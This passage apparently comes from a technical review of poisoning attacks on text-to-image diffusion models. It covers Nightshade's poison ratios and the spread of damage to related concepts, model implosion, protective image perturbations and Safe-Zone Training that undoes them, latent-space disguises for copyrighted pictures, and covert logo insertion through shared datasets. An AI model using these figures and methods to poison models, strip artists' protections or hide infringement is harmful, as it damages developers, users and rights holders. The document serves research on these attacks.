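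Counting single words understates the clean data, since a picture captioned "a sleeping puppy" also teaches a model about dogs. A second count therefore includes the pictures of related concepts. Two concepts count as related if CLIP's text encoder places their vectors less than 4.8 apart, a threshold taken from measured distances between synonyms. Even then, more than 92 per cent of concepts each accounted for less than 0.2 per cent of the pictures.

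The abstract of the Nightshade paper puts the number of training images per concept "on the order of thousands". That fits the small dataset the researchers used to train their own model, but the ten popular prompt words they list have far more images in LAION-Aesthetic, from about 52,000 for "alien" to 1.3 million for "night".

Shan and colleagues ran the dirty-label attack on 15 objects and found that those rarer in the training data were easier to corrupt. Counting how often an object and its related concepts appeared predicted the attack's success better than counting the object's word alone.

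### The ratio of poisoned to clean pictures

Shan and colleagues added clean LAION-5B images to the training set of LD-CC, the small model they train from scratch. The number of Nightshade images needed for a success rate above 90 per cent rose linearly with the number of clean images related to the target, and averaged 2 per cent of that number.

LD-CC normally trains on about 2,260 clean pictures related to each concept, and 2 per cent of that is 45. That number seems slightly too low, since 50 Nightshade pictures gave success rates of only 70 to 80 per cent in the main tests. The large public models trained on an average of 986,000 pictures related to each concept. If the 2 per cent ratio held at that scale, an attacker would need about 19,700 poisoned pictures to corrupt one concept in such a model during its initial training. Shan and colleagues did not test this, and a single attempt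 would require training a model of that size from scratch.

The table applies the same 2 per cent to some of the words listed in the paper. The shares come from the paper, and the other figures are calculated from them using a total of 600 million pairs.

| Concept | Share of captions with the word | Share of pictures, with related concepts | Related pictures | 2% of related pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
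| Portrait | 0.17% | 3.28% | 19.7 million | 394,000 |
| Sculpture | 0.032% | 0.98% | 5.9 million | 118,000 |
| Dragon | 0.049% | 0.104% | 624,000 | 12,500 |
| Anime | 0.027% | 0.036% | 216,000 | 4,300 |
| Alien | 0.0087% | 0.012% | 72,000 | 1,400 |

"Sculpture" and "anime" appear in captions about equally often, but the attacker would need 27 times as much poison for "sculpture" because so many related words support it. All these figures assume that a straight-line trend measured on a small model continues with much more clean data, from about 30 times LD-CC's usual 2,260 pictures for "alien" to almost 9,000 times for "portrait". The trend could bend in either direction, so the attacker could need more or less poison than estimated.

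It is surprising that 2 per cent is enough, because the training loss is an average. A denoiser that minimised it exactly would hardly move towards cats if 98 per cent of the relevant pictures showed dogs. One likely reason is that the poisoned pictures are consistent, which lets a few of them outweigh many varied ones. Another is that many of the 2,260 related pictures have captions that use a different word or mention the dog in passing, while Nightshade's captions concentrate on the word "dog". Poison may therefore make up far more than 2 per cent of the pairs with captions close to "a photo of dog".

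### Why 100 pictures are enough for a small update

The often-cited figure of about 100 poisoned images comes mainly from continued training, in which the victim updates an already trained model on 100,000 clean pairs (50,000 according to the paper's appendix) plus the poisoned ones. The 986,000 images from which the model first learned a concept are not used in this update and affect the result only through the weights they helped produce.

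For an average concept, about 0.16 per cent of the original 600 million pictures were related to it. If the proportion is the same in the update, 100,000 clean pairs contain about 164 related pictures, and 100 poisoned pictures make up 38 per cent of the update's pictures related to the target. With 50,000 clean pairs, the share is 55 per cent.

The 2 per cent ratio doesn't apply here. One hundred poisoned pictures are equal to 0.01 per cent of the 986,000 related clean pictures in the original training data and about 60 per cent of the 164 in the update. If a company updated its model on 10 million pairs, the update would include about 16,400 related clean pictures, and the attacker would probably need more than 100 poisoned ones to overcome them. Shan and colleagues did not vary the size of the update, so we don't know how many more. Their figure applies to one concept and a small update,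 and it is weak evidence about a model trained from scratch on billions of pictures.

An attacker may also poison one update and then stop. To test this case, Shan and colleagues further trained copies of SD-V2 that they had poisoned with 100, 300 or 500 pictures, using random clean pairs from LAION-5B. The attack weakened as the clean data accumulated, but on the copy poisoned with 500 pictures it still had a success rate of 84 per cent after 200,000 clean pairs.

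That persistence is not very surprising, because little of the random data concerns the damaged concept, so it repairs the model slowly. By the estimate above, 200,000 random pairs contain only about 330 pictures related to an average concept, fewer than the 500 poisoned ones. A developer who knew the target could select clean pictures of it, but this was not tested in the experiment.

### Damage to neighbouring concepts

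A user whose prompts for "dog" no longer work might try "big puppy" instead. To test whether such substitutes work, Shan and colleagues poisoned one concept in SD-XL and prompted the model for 1,999 others. They grouped these other concepts by how far their text vectors were from the poisoned concept's. The table gives each group's attack success rate, as measured with CLIP.

| Distance from the target | Concepts in the group | 100 poisoned pictures | 200 | 300 |
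|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the target itself) | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| Above 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

With 200 pictures, the attack disables the target and the five nearest concepts almost equally. It also heavily damages the next 13 and partially damages about 50 more. Clean models fail in up to 8 per cent of cases on this measure, so the 5 or 6 per cent in the last row indicates no damage.

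*Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* attributes this spread to the structure that related concepts share in text-vector space. This explanation fits the table well. Nearby text vectors produce similar keys and values in the cross-attention layers, so a weight change that redirects "dog" also redirects "puppy".

Nearness in text space explains only part of the spread. After an attack on "fantasy art", SD-XL also failed on "a painting by Michael Whelan", a well-known fantasy artist, while pictures in the style of Van Gogh remained normal. Shan and colleagues then tested 195 artists and the styles they are known for. They poisoned a style such as cubism and then asked for "a painting by Picasso" without naming the style. With 100 poisoned pictures, the success rate on artists' names was 77 to 81 per cent across the four models, and with 200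 it was 91 to 96 per cent. The artist and the style probably share weights in the denoiser because the model learned both from similar pictures.

An attacker can widen the damage by including words close to the target, as well as the target itself, in the poisoned captions. With 200 poisoned images, this raised the success rate from 79 to 90 per cent for concepts at a distance of 3 to 6 from the target, but made no difference beyond a distance of 9.

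Attacks on unrelated concepts can coexist in one model. Shan and colleagues used 100 poisoned images to make "dog" produce cats and another 100 to make "fantasy art" produce impressionist images. A prompt with both phrases produced a cat in a roughly impressionist style. They show sample pictures but give no success rate for such combinations.

### Prompts in other languages

Most captions on the web are in English, and so is the poison in these experiments. In *Why Do Non-English Languages Exhibit Higher Vulnerability to Data Poisoning Attacks*, a poster at the 2026 NDSS security symposium, Kakebayashi and Mori studied how English poison affects prompts in other languages. They updated SD-V2 and SD-XL on 100,000 clean image-caption pairs and up to 1,000 pairs with mismatched English captions. They tested four switches: dog to cat, airplane to car, cat to horse and panda to sheep. They translated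 the test prompts into nine other languages and left out any combination of language and object that the clean model could not draw.

In SD-V2, every other language was more vulnerable than English. With 100 poisoned pairs, the success rate was 0.8 per cent for English prompts, 24.9 per cent for Japanese and 29.8 per cent for Indonesian. With 250 pairs, it exceeded 50 per cent for Japanese and Indonesian. In SD-XL, Spanish and Portuguese were about as vulnerable as English, while Indonesian, Japanese and Turkish remained highly vulnerable.

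Kakebayashi and Mori compared these rates with two properties of each language. Vulnerability did not correlate significantly with the number of pre-training samples in that language (r = −0.39, p = 0.30). It correlated strongly with the language's average grammatical, geographical and genealogical distance from English (r = 0.86, p = 0.003), though with so few languages the estimate is imprecise. They trace the problem to the text encoders, which learned mainly from English. In a two-dimensional plot of the text vectors, Indonesian, Japanese and Turkish prompts formed isolated clusters away from English prompts with the same meaning.

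This seems to conflict with Shan and colleagues' finding that damage faded with distance from the poisoned word, which implies that prompts in isolated clusters should be safer. Kakebayashi and Mori suggest that the misalignment may have kept the model from learning robust features for these languages, so that a small change in the weights is enough to break them. Their repair experiment supports the view that misalignment is the problem. They trained SD-V2's text encoder on a million samples in Indonesian and a million in Japanese, then repeated the attack with 100 poisoned pairs. The success rate fell to 0.8 per cent for Indonesian and 1.2 per cent for Japanese. When they trained only the denoiser on the same Indonesian samples, the Indonesian success rate was 15.6 per cent. Image quality for English prompts declined slightly, with the FID rising from 13.3 to 15.3.

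The English result, which comes from a separate group, is also a partial check on Nightshade's baseline. One hundred mismatched pairs had practically no effect, which agrees with Shan and colleagues' finding that the undisguised attack needs several hundred. The poster did not test Nightshade's altered photographs.

### Many concepts poisoned at once

If many people attack different concepts in the same model, the damage can reach prompts that none of them targeted, an effect called model implosion. Shan and colleagues picked nouns at random from the training captions and added 100 Nightshade pictures for each. They generated 20,000 pictures from the captions of MSCOCO, a standard dataset of everyday scenes, and computed the average CLIP score and the FID.

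| Poisoned concepts | SD-XL: CLIP score | SD-XL: FID | LD-CC: CLIP score | LD-CC: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 15.0 | 0.31 | 17.2 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 28.5 | 0.29 | 22.5 |
| 250 | 0.24 | 39.6 | 0.27 | 29.3 |
| 500 | 0.21 | 47.4 | 0.24 | 36.1 |
| 1,000 | not reported | not reported | 0.22 | 44.2 |

For comparison, AttnGAN, a 2017 generator, scored 0.26 and 35.5, and a program that outputs random noise scored 0.20 and 49.4. SD-XL therefore scored worse than AttnGAN with 250 poisoned concepts, and it scored close to random noise with 500.

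Some of this decline could come from the combined effects of many ordinary attacks. In the distance table above, each concept has 18 neighbours within a distance of 6 and 70 within a distance of 9, out of 2,000. If concepts were evenly spread, poisoning 250 of them would put about two within 6 of any given word and about nine within 9, so few words would be far from every poisoned concept. Shan and colleagues also show damaged pictures for "seashell", which they chose because it is far from most other concepts, so spread between neighbours probably doesn't explain all of the decline. They suspected that mismatched pairs corrupt the cross-attention layers in general, but left the question to later work.

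### Alignment Difficulty

Ding, Li and colleagues (2024) took up that question in *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models*. Four of the five authors had also worked on Nightshade, so their study is not an independent replication. They replace the training of cross-attention with a simpler problem they call supervised graph alignment.

In the text graph, each point is the vector of a possible caption, and the links between points record how similar the captions are. The image graph represents pictures in the same way. Aligning the graphs means finding the matching picture for every caption. The alignment is "supervised" because the training pairs serve as worked examples. The model can also rely on two regularities: a caption and its picture should be close in a shared space such as CLIP's, and similar captions should belong to similar pictures.

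Alignment Difficulty (AD) measures how far a set of training pairs violates those regularities. For a training set 𝒯 of N pairs, each with a picture xᵢ and a caption yᵢ, it is

AD(𝒯) = (α/N) · Σᵢ D(xᵢ, yᵢ) + ((1 − α)/N²) · Σᵢ Σₖ |D_img(xᵢ, xₖ) − D_txt(yᵢ, yₖ)|

D is the distance between a picture and a caption, D_img the distance between two pictures, and D_txt the distance between two captions, all scaled from 0 to 1. The single sum, which Ding and colleagues call feature AD, is the average mismatch between the picture and caption in each pair. The double sum, structure AD, compares every pair with every other. It grows when two captions are alike but their pictures are not, or the reverse. The weight α is 0.8 in the main results.

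Ding and colleagues prove that AD can rise with the number of poisoned concepts. The proof assumes an idealised dataset in which the distance between two pictures, or between two captions, is 0 if they show or describe the same concept and 1 otherwise. The distance between a picture and its caption is 0 if the pair is clean and 1 if it is poisoned. Every concept has the same number of pairs, the attacker replaces the same number of pairs in each poisoned concept, and each poisoned concept has its own destination.

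A small example shows why AD rises. If a dataset has ten concepts with ten pairs each, and four of the "dog" pairs are given pictures of cats, the average mismatch within pairs rises by 4/100, or 0.04. Each of the four poisoned pairs also conflicts with the six remaining dog pairs, which have the same caption but a different animal, and with the ten genuine cat pairs, which show the same animal under a different caption. That makes 4 × 16 = 64 conflicts, and the double sum counts each of them twice, so structure AD rises by 128/10,000, or 0.0128. With α at 0.8, the total increase is about 0.035. Each further concept poisoned this way, with its own unpoisoned destination, adds another 0.035.

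The proof covers only AD and does not establish that a model will fail. Ding and colleagues conjecture that once AD exceeds what the model can learn, the model produces a weighted average of the conflicting images paired with each caption, which may depict nothing in particular.

### What the implosion experiments found

To test the framework, Ding and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 50,000 image-text pairs. They chose the poisoned concepts from the 500 most common nouns in their data and used 40 poisoned pictures for each. With every model, they generated five pictures of each of 1,000 concepts. Half of these concepts came from a separate list of nouns that they never poisoned. Accuracy is the share of generated pictures with a CLIP score above 0.236, a threshold that 90 per cent of a clean model's pictures pass.

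| Poison | Poisoned concepts | AD | Accuracy, unpoisoned concepts | Accuracy, poisoned concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.441 | 90% | n/a |
| Dirty-label | 100 | 0.470 | 66% | 64% |
| Dirty-label | 250 | 0.515 | 44% | 43% |
| Dirty-label | 500 | 0.592 | 34% | 37% |
| Clean-label (Nightshade) | 100 | 0.446 | 72% | 81% |
| Clean-label (Nightshade) | 250 | 0.453 | 62% | 60% |
| Clean-label (Nightshade) | 500 | 0.465 | 55% | 58% |

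In imploded models, unpoisoned concepts suffer about as much as poisoned ones. By contrast, when Ding and colleagues used 1 per cent of the data to poison a single concept, accuracy on that concept fell to 12 per cent, while accuracy on other concepts remained at 83 per cent. In the imploded models, the cross-attention maps for unpoisoned words such as "balloon" became scattered noise. For prompts with two objects, the maps of the two words became nearly identical, so the model could no longer match each word to its part of the picture.

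Damage and AD rise together within each type of poison, but this supports the graph theory less than it appears to. Structure AD, the part that uses the graphs, fell slightly as the poison increased, from 0.149 in the clean data to 0.144 with 500 dirty-label concepts, whereas the idealised proof suggests it should rise. All of the increase in AD came from feature AD, the average mismatch between captions and pictures. A plain count of mismatched pairs might have predicted the damage just as well.

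AD values also can't be compared reliably between the two types of poison. Poisoning 500 concepts with clean-label images gave an AD of 0.465 and an accuracy of 55 per cent on unpoisoned concepts. Poisoning 100 concepts with dirty-label images gave a slightly higher AD, 0.470, but a better accuracy of 66 per cent. A likely cause is that Ding and colleagues compute the distances with CLIP, whose features Nightshade's alterations barely affect, so the calculation misses much of the mismatch that reaches the denoiser through the image encoder.

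When Ding and colleagues repeated the experiment with 500 less common nouns, ranked 1,501 to 2,000 by frequency, the poisoning did almost as much harm as poisoning the top 500. Stable Diffusion 2.1 collapsed faster than version 1.5. With only 100 poisoned concepts, the share of its pictures that passed both the CLIP threshold and an automatic test of visual quality fell from 89 to 18 per cent, and many pictures were a single block of colour. For SD-XL, the same share fell from 88 to 50 per cent. They suspect that the models' VAEs are the cause, because training on high-quality pictures may have left them unable to decode unusual latents.

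Results on two small classification datasets show that implosion is not inevitable. After an attack on eight of CIFAR-10's ten classes, accuracy on the two clean classes was still 87 per cent. Ding and colleagues think that ten simple labels leave too little variety for the associations to become entangled. On ImageNet, they fine-tuned a model on 5,000 pairs from 100 classes. Mislabelling 10 classes reduced accuracy on the others only from 74 to 72 per cent, and mislabelling 50 reduced it to 57 per cent. Mislabelling all 100 reduced accuracy to 19 per cent, but the fine-tuning data then contained no correct pairs.

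Ding and colleagues state three limits of their analysis. It cannot determine the AD value at which a model implodes, because this depends on the model's architecture and vector spaces. AD values from different datasets are not comparable. The formulas cover training from scratch and poisoning a clean model, but not further training of an already poisoned model.

They tried such further training on the model with 500 clean-label concepts. Its overall accuracy rose from 57 to 70 per cent after 10,000 clean pairs, but 20,000 more raised it only to 73 per cent, far below the original 90. They conclude that a developer would do better to return to a copy saved before the attack.

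### How much of the data must be poisoned

When Ding and colleagues poisoned 500 concepts with 40 pictures each, the poison made up 40 per cent of the fine-tuning data (20,000 of 50,000 pictures), although they describe 40 pictures per concept as a weak attack. The share was 20 per cent with 250 concepts and 8 per cent with 100, and 8 per cent was already enough to reduce accuracy on unpoisoned concepts by 24 points.

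Poisoned images also made up a large share of the training data in the Nightshade experiments. Poisoning 250 concepts with 100 images each added 25,000 images to the 100,000 clean ones, or a fifth of the total. If the clean set held only 50,000, the share was a third. LD-CC, trained from scratch on a million text-image pairs, suffered a similar level of damage with 50,000 poisoned images, just under 5 per cent of the total.

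Ding and colleagues also trained models from scratch on 150,000 pairs, but they report the share of poisoned data inconsistently. One passage gives 40 poisoned images per concept, which for 500 concepts would be 13 per cent of the data. Another gives the same share as before, 40 per cent. The AD values almost exactly match those of the 50,000-pair sets, which suggests that 40 per cent is correct.

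An attacker who must poison shares this large loses much of the advantage that concept sparsity gives. The case for Nightshade starts from the premise that nobody without special access could poison even 1 per cent of a web-scale dataset. Five per cent of 600 million pairs is 30 million pictures. One GPU could make 20,000 poisoned pictures in about 22 days, at 94 seconds each, but getting them into a training set in such a high proportion is much harder. Implosion therefore seems plausible mainly when a developer updates a model on tens of thousands of pictures from a single source, such as an art-sharing site where many members poison their work.

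An attacker who controls the captions could more easily poison a high proportion of the training data. Some developers discard the original text and caption every image with a vision-language model, a network that takes in images and writes text. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) describes an attack that poisons these captioning models. In principle, a corrupted captioning model could mislabel a large part of a dataset without the attacker posting any images.

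Owners of rare concepts are in a better position than most attackers. Shan and colleagues give the example of Disney applying Nightshade to its pictures of Cinderella. A company that publishes a large share of all pictures of a character could poison far more than 2 per cent of them, and it would need to damage only that one concept to deter a developer from using its pictures.

### Evidence from outside the laboratory

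Shan and colleagues released Nightshade as a standalone app for Windows and Mac, and report 250,000 downloads in the first five days. They had begun discussions with several companies that wanted to use it on copyrighted material. They informed Google, Meta, Stability AI and OpenAI before publication.

Downloads of Nightshade show that artists are interested in it, but not how many altered pictures people have posted, how many of those pictures crawlers have collected, or how many have survived a developer's filters and resizing. It remains unknown whether Nightshade has damaged any deployed commercial model. An outsider would find it hard to tell, since a developer who noticed a damaged concept could go back to an earlier version of the model before releasing anything.

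Shan and colleagues, Ding and colleagues, and Kakebayashi and Mori all worked with generators whose denoiser is a U-Net, so the counts of 50, 100 or 200 pictures were measured on that older design. Several newer generators use a transformer that processes the text and the image together, without the separate cross-attention layers on which the implosion theory rests. The basic argument for targeted poisoning should still apply to them, because their training data is just as sparse in any single concept.

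## Poisoning the small image sets used for fine-tuning

Poisoned pictures aimed at a general model have to compete with clean pictures of the same concept. Personalisation removes most of that competition, because someone who wants a model to draw a particular toy, face or painting style gathers only a few pictures, often from a single source, and whoever controls that source can poison all of them. The number of poisoned pictures then matters much less, and the outcome depends on whether training picks up the alteration and whether the user can remove it beforehand.

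The poisoner is often an artist or photographer who alters their own work before posting it, so that nobody can teach a model to imitate it. In that case, a technique that researchers call a defence against poisoning helps the person doing the fine-tuning copy the work.

### Textual inversion and DreamBooth

Textual inversion typically uses three to five pictures. It adds one new token to the model's vocabulary, written here as S*, and adjusts only the vector v that represents this token:

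v* = argminᵥ E ‖ε − ε_θ(zₜ, t, c(v))‖²

This is the ordinary diffusion loss averaged over the user's pictures, where c(v) is the text encoder's output for a prompt such as "a photo of S*". The weights of the denoiser and both encoders stay fixed. In Stable Diffusion 1.5 the vector v has 768 numbers, so the method searches the text encoder's input space for the single point that best describes the pictures. Afterwards the user can put S* into any prompt.

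DreamBooth changes the weights of the model itself. The user describes the pictures with a unique identifier and an ordinary noun, for example "a [identifier] dog", and training minimises

L = L_ref + λ · L_prior

L_ref is the diffusion loss on the user's pictures. L_prior is the same loss on general pictures of dogs, which helps the model retain what other dogs look like, and λ sets the weight of L_prior. Attackers can also use personalisation to plant a backdoor in a model that others download, which is a separate problem from poisoned pictures.

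### What the protective methods optimise

Glaze, AdvDM, Anti-DreamBooth and Mist, all from 2023, add a small change δ to a picture x before its owner publishes it. Styborski, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?*, sort such tools by the part of the generator that the optimiser works against. An encoder attack chooses a target picture x_g and moves the latent of x towards the latent of the target:

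minimise ‖Enc(x + δ) − Enc(x_g)‖²

Enc is the image encoder. An attack on the denoiser has no target picture. It makes the noise in the altered picture as hard as possible to predict:

maximise E ‖ε − ε_θ(z′ₜ, t)‖²

Here z′ₜ is the noisy latent of the altered picture. In both cases, a limit κ on the size of δ keeps the change hard to see. This limit usually applies to each colour value separately.

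| Tool (all 2023) | Objective | Intended effect on the user's training |
|---|---|---|
| Glaze | Minimise the distance to the latent of the same artwork in another style | The model learns the other style |
| AdvDM | Maximise the denoising loss | The model fails to learn the subject or style |
| Anti-DreamBooth | Maximise the denoising loss | The model fails to learn the person or subject |
| Mist | Both kinds of objective together | Both |

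A denoiser attack raises the same loss that fine-tuning tries to lower, so training reduces an error that has little to do with the subject of the pictures. An attacker can instead lower the loss so that the model has less to learn from each picture. Xue and colleagues showed in 2023 that this also works.

Styborski and colleagues tested six poisons on Stable Diffusion 1.5: AdvDM, the method of Xue and colleagues (SDS), a loss-lowering version of each, and two PhotoGuard attacks, one on the encoder and one on the whole image-generation process. Each poison could change a colour value by up to 16 out of 256. The tests did not include Glaze, Anti-DreamBooth or the combined form of Mist, so the results apply to those tools only by analogy.

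### When the poison acts during training

Researchers often use the denoiser's cross-attention maps to find out which part of a picture a token affects. Styborski and colleagues consider these maps unreliable because the text encoder mixes the vectors of all tokens before they reach the cross-attention layers. For the prompt "a puppy wearing a hat", the map for the marker that opens every prompt was bright over much of the picture, while the maps for "puppy" and "hat" were dim and blurred. The cross-attention maps in the studies of Nightshade and model implosion may be unreliable for the same reason.

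They propose semantic sensitivity maps instead. To make one for token n, they replace the token's vector with a random one from the vocabulary and measure how far the noise prediction changes at each location:

SSMₙ = E ‖ε_θ(zₜ, t, c) − ε_θ(zₜ, t, c′ₙ)‖²_ch

Here, c is the text encoder's output for the original prompt, and c′ₙ is its output after the replacement. The subscript "ch" means the sum covers only the channels of the latent, leaving one value for each location. E is the average over many random replacements. A high value means the prediction at that location depends strongly on the token.

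Before textual inversion began, the maps for the new token already highlighted the unfamiliar object in both clean and poisoned pictures, at timesteps from about 300 to 700 out of 1,000. After 500 training steps, the object was more distinct in the maps of clean pictures, but the maps of poisoned pictures had become very noisy, especially at low and middle timesteps, and the token's influence extended far beyond the object.

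The pattern across timesteps follows from the loss. At t = 0 the latent contains no noise, so it doesn't help to predict ε, and the best guess is zero whatever the prompt is. The loss is at its highest, but the token cannot reduce it. At t = 1,000 the latent is pure noise, so the model only has to return its input, and the loss is close to zero regardless of the prompt. Training therefore changes the token mainly at low and middle timesteps, below about 600. A poison optimised against the same loss also has its main effect there.

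To check this, Styborski and colleagues measured the loss on 1,000 pictures from LAION-Aesthetic at 21 timesteps. AdvDM raised the loss at low and middle timesteps but left it unchanged at zero and at high ones. The measured losses followed the predicted curve, even though the derivation assumes that latents are Gaussian and the researchers found this to be only roughly true. The pattern should reverse in models that predict the picture instead of the noise.

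The encoder attack shows a similar bias even though its optimiser never runs the denoiser. Styborski and colleagues suggest this is because the attack alters z₀, which makes up most of the noisy latent when t is low.

Stopping the training early does not avoid the poison, because there is no phase in which the token has learned the object but not yet the poison. The study measured success as the similarity between generated pictures and the clean originals, using the features of DINOv2, a general vision network. On the study's own set of ten objects, similarity rose from 0.36 after 1,000 steps to 0.44 after 5,000 when the training pictures were clean. With AdvDM's poison, it was 0.09 after 1,000 steps and 0.10 after both 5,000 and 10,000.

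### Where in the picture learning goes wrong

The poison also changes which part of the picture the token learns from. The squared error is summed over every location, and the limit κ applies to each colour value separately, so the objective favours changing nearly every pixel by almost κ. The resulting pattern covers the background as thoroughly as the object.

Styborski and colleagues tracked the loss inside and outside the object's outline during training. With clean pictures, textual inversion reduced the loss inside the outline but had little effect outside it. This makes sense because the user's pictures share the object but have different backgrounds. With poisoned pictures, the loss fell by the same proportion in both areas. The sensitivity maps are consistent with this, since the share of the token's influence within the object rose during clean training but never during poisoned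 training.

### Safe-Zone Training

From these findings Styborski and colleagues developed Safe-Zone Training, which changes textual inversion in three ways. It first compresses the pictures as JPEG files at a low quality setting of 25, which replaces much of the carefully computed alteration with ordinary compression errors. It then trains only at timesteps of 500 and above. Finally, it counts the error only in and near the object:

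minimise E ‖(ε_θ(zₜ, t, c) − ε) ⊙ M‖²

The mask M is 1 on the object and in a 16-pixel margin around it, and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ is elementwise multiplication. Because the mask applies to the error and not the picture, the denoiser still receives the background as context. Masking the picture gave worse results, and masking the latent was worse still.

The main test used CustomConcept101, a public collection for personalisation research. For each subject, Styborski and colleagues generated 120 pictures from 24 prompts and compared them with the clean training pictures. The table gives the average DINOv2 similarity.

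| Defence | Clean pictures | AdvDM | Encoder attack | Average of six poisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Regeneration | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| PDMPure | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| AdvClean | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| JPEG | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Timesteps of 600 and above | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Loss mask | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
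| JPEG and timesteps of 600 and above | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| JPEG and loss mask | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Safe-Zone Training | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The existing methods Regeneration, PDMPure and AdvClean try to remove the alteration from the pictures before training. Safe-Zone Training did much better than any of them, and its average result on poisoned pictures equals that of ordinary textual inversion on clean ones. Anyone who wants to copy a protected object can apparently undo these six poisons with a common file format and small changes to the training program.

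The timestep restriction, the most original part of the method, contributes the least. Used alone, it raised the average only from 0.21 to 0.22. It helped against AdvDM and SDS but hurt against the loss-lowering versions, where similarity fell from 0.33 to 0.27 and from 0.31 to 0.23. With JPEG and the mask already in place, it raised the average by 0.01. It is more useful without a mask, where it raised the result for JPEG alone from 0.37 to 0.43.

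The mask also limits the method. Styborski and colleagues tested objects, which a segmentation program can outline. A painter's style fills the whole canvas, so a mask has nothing to exclude, and someone imitating a style would have to rely on JPEG compression and the choice of timesteps. Their results do not show how well that would work against Glaze. The six poisons are also older than the defence, and a new poison could include JPEG compression in its optimisation.

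The damage from the poison itself varied widely with the model and the personalisation method. In the next table, all poisons come from Stable Diffusion 1.5, the pictures show the ten objects, and the user applies no defence.

| Model and method | Clean pictures | Encoder attack | Average of six poisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, textual inversion | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, textual inversion | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
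| Stable Diffusion 1.5 with rectified flow, textual inversion | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Stable Diffusion XL, textual inversion | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, LoRA | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, Custom Diffusion | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.25 |

Custom Diffusion resembles DreamBooth but trains only the cross-attention weights and a new token. Most of the poisons harmed Custom Diffusion and LoRA only moderately, but the encoder attack still harmed them severely. When Styborski and colleagues turned on Custom Diffusion's usual cropping and rescaling, which also restricts the loss to part of the picture, all six poisons became almost harmless. An encoder attack therefore offers the best chance of protecting pictures when the copier's fine-tuning method is unknown, but it isn't reliable.

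Stable Diffusion XL was hardly affected, and Styborski and colleagues are unsure why. One possible reason is that its developers trained a new image encoder for it, whereas versions 1.5 and 2.1 share one. Yet Shan and colleagues' Nightshade pictures, made with Stable Diffusion 2, usually worked against the XL version. The two studies used different alterations and different kinds of training, so their results do not directly contradict each other. With XL, treating pictures as a precaution can also do harm, since JPEG compression reduced similarity on clean pictures from 0.35 to 0.22.

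### Training on a picture that is not in the dataset

The denoiser trains only on latents, so two pictures with nearly the same latent have nearly the same effect on its training, however different they look. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Disguised Copyright Infringement of Latent Diffusion Models*, use this to train on a protected picture without including it in the dataset. In their scenario, the person who prepares the training data is trying to hide the use of the protected picture.

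A copyright claim in the United States requires evidence that the accused had access to the work and produced something substantially similar. Lu and colleagues point to Andersen v. Stability AI, which a court allowed to proceed because copyrighted pictures were found in LAION-5B. If a dataset contains only disguised versions of copyrighted pictures, a person looking through it won't recognize them.

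To make a disguise x_d, they take a protected picture x_c and a harmless base picture x_b and solve

minimise α · D₁(x_b, x_d) + D₂(Enc(x_c), Enc(x_d))

D₁ measures the visible difference between the disguise and the base picture, combining a measure of structural similarity with the average difference between pixels. D₂ is the distance between the latents of the disguise and the protected picture. A large α keeps the disguise close to the base picture, and a small one brings its latent closer to the protected picture's. The idea comes from a 2018 attack on classifiers, which Nightshade also adapts. A disguise needs no caption, though, and is meant to make the model reproduce the protected picture, whereas Nightshade is meant to break the link between a word and its image.

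Lu and colleagues made three or four disguises for each target and ran textual inversion on the disguises alone. They used a latent diffusion model with 1.45 billion parameters and kept its weights fixed. In the easiest case, they photographed water bottles and added a letter "A" to the photographs to make the protected pictures. The disguises looked like plain bottles, but the learned token produced pictures with the letter. They also hid Van Gogh's *Sunflowers* and the style of *The Starry Night* in other pictures. Textual inversion starts from the vector of an ordinary word. They chose a word that matched the visible content of the disguise, but changing it made little difference.

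Lu and colleagues judged the results mainly by eye and gave no success rate comparable to those for Nightshade. Their method also requires the encoder that the user will train with, which is easy to arrange when the encoder is public and frozen, and easier still when the same person makes the disguises and does the training. Passing a disguise through the encoder and then the decoder should return something like the hidden picture, and they propose this as a test for suspicious pictures.

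Later experiments suggest that disguises work only for some pairs of pictures. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) return to the method in an appendix to *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, a study mainly of classifiers. The eight researchers include all five who developed the disguises. They used a view of Tübingen in the style of *The Starry Night* as the protected picture and the same view in watercolour as the base picture.

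The disguise worked with the sharp watercolour but weakened as the watercolour was blurred. With a blurring filter more than ten pixels wide, textual inversion learned nothing useful. It also failed when the protected picture was a simple moon on a blue sky, in the same style. The base picture apparently needs detailed structure, and perhaps a layout like the target's, so not just any harmless photograph will work. But each finding rests on a single example and both concern style, so they are weak evidence about hidden objects or symbols.

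### Logos that appear without a trigger

The *Silent Branding Attack* makes a model draw a logo in response to ordinary prompts. A third party adds the logo to attractive pictures, leaves their captions unchanged and uploads the pictures as a free dataset to a platform such as Hugging Face, where users download it for fine-tuning. Because the pictures contain the logo itself, the attack does not depend on fooling an encoder.

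One attack exploits a tendency of fine-tuned models that users of DreamBooth and textual inversion already knew as a nuisance. If the same background appears in all the training pictures, the model tends to reproduce it even though no caption mentions it. In a demonstration of the attack, Stable Diffusion XL was fine-tuned on pictures containing the same toy in different places and styles, with captions that never mentioned the toy. The model then put the toy into every picture shown for ordinary prompts such as "a cozy campfire scene".

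The attack needs no trigger because of the diffusion loss. Nightshade ties its false content to one word, but here the logo appears in images with all kinds of captions. Since no word predicts the logo, the model lowers its loss by drawing it some of the time, regardless of the prompt.

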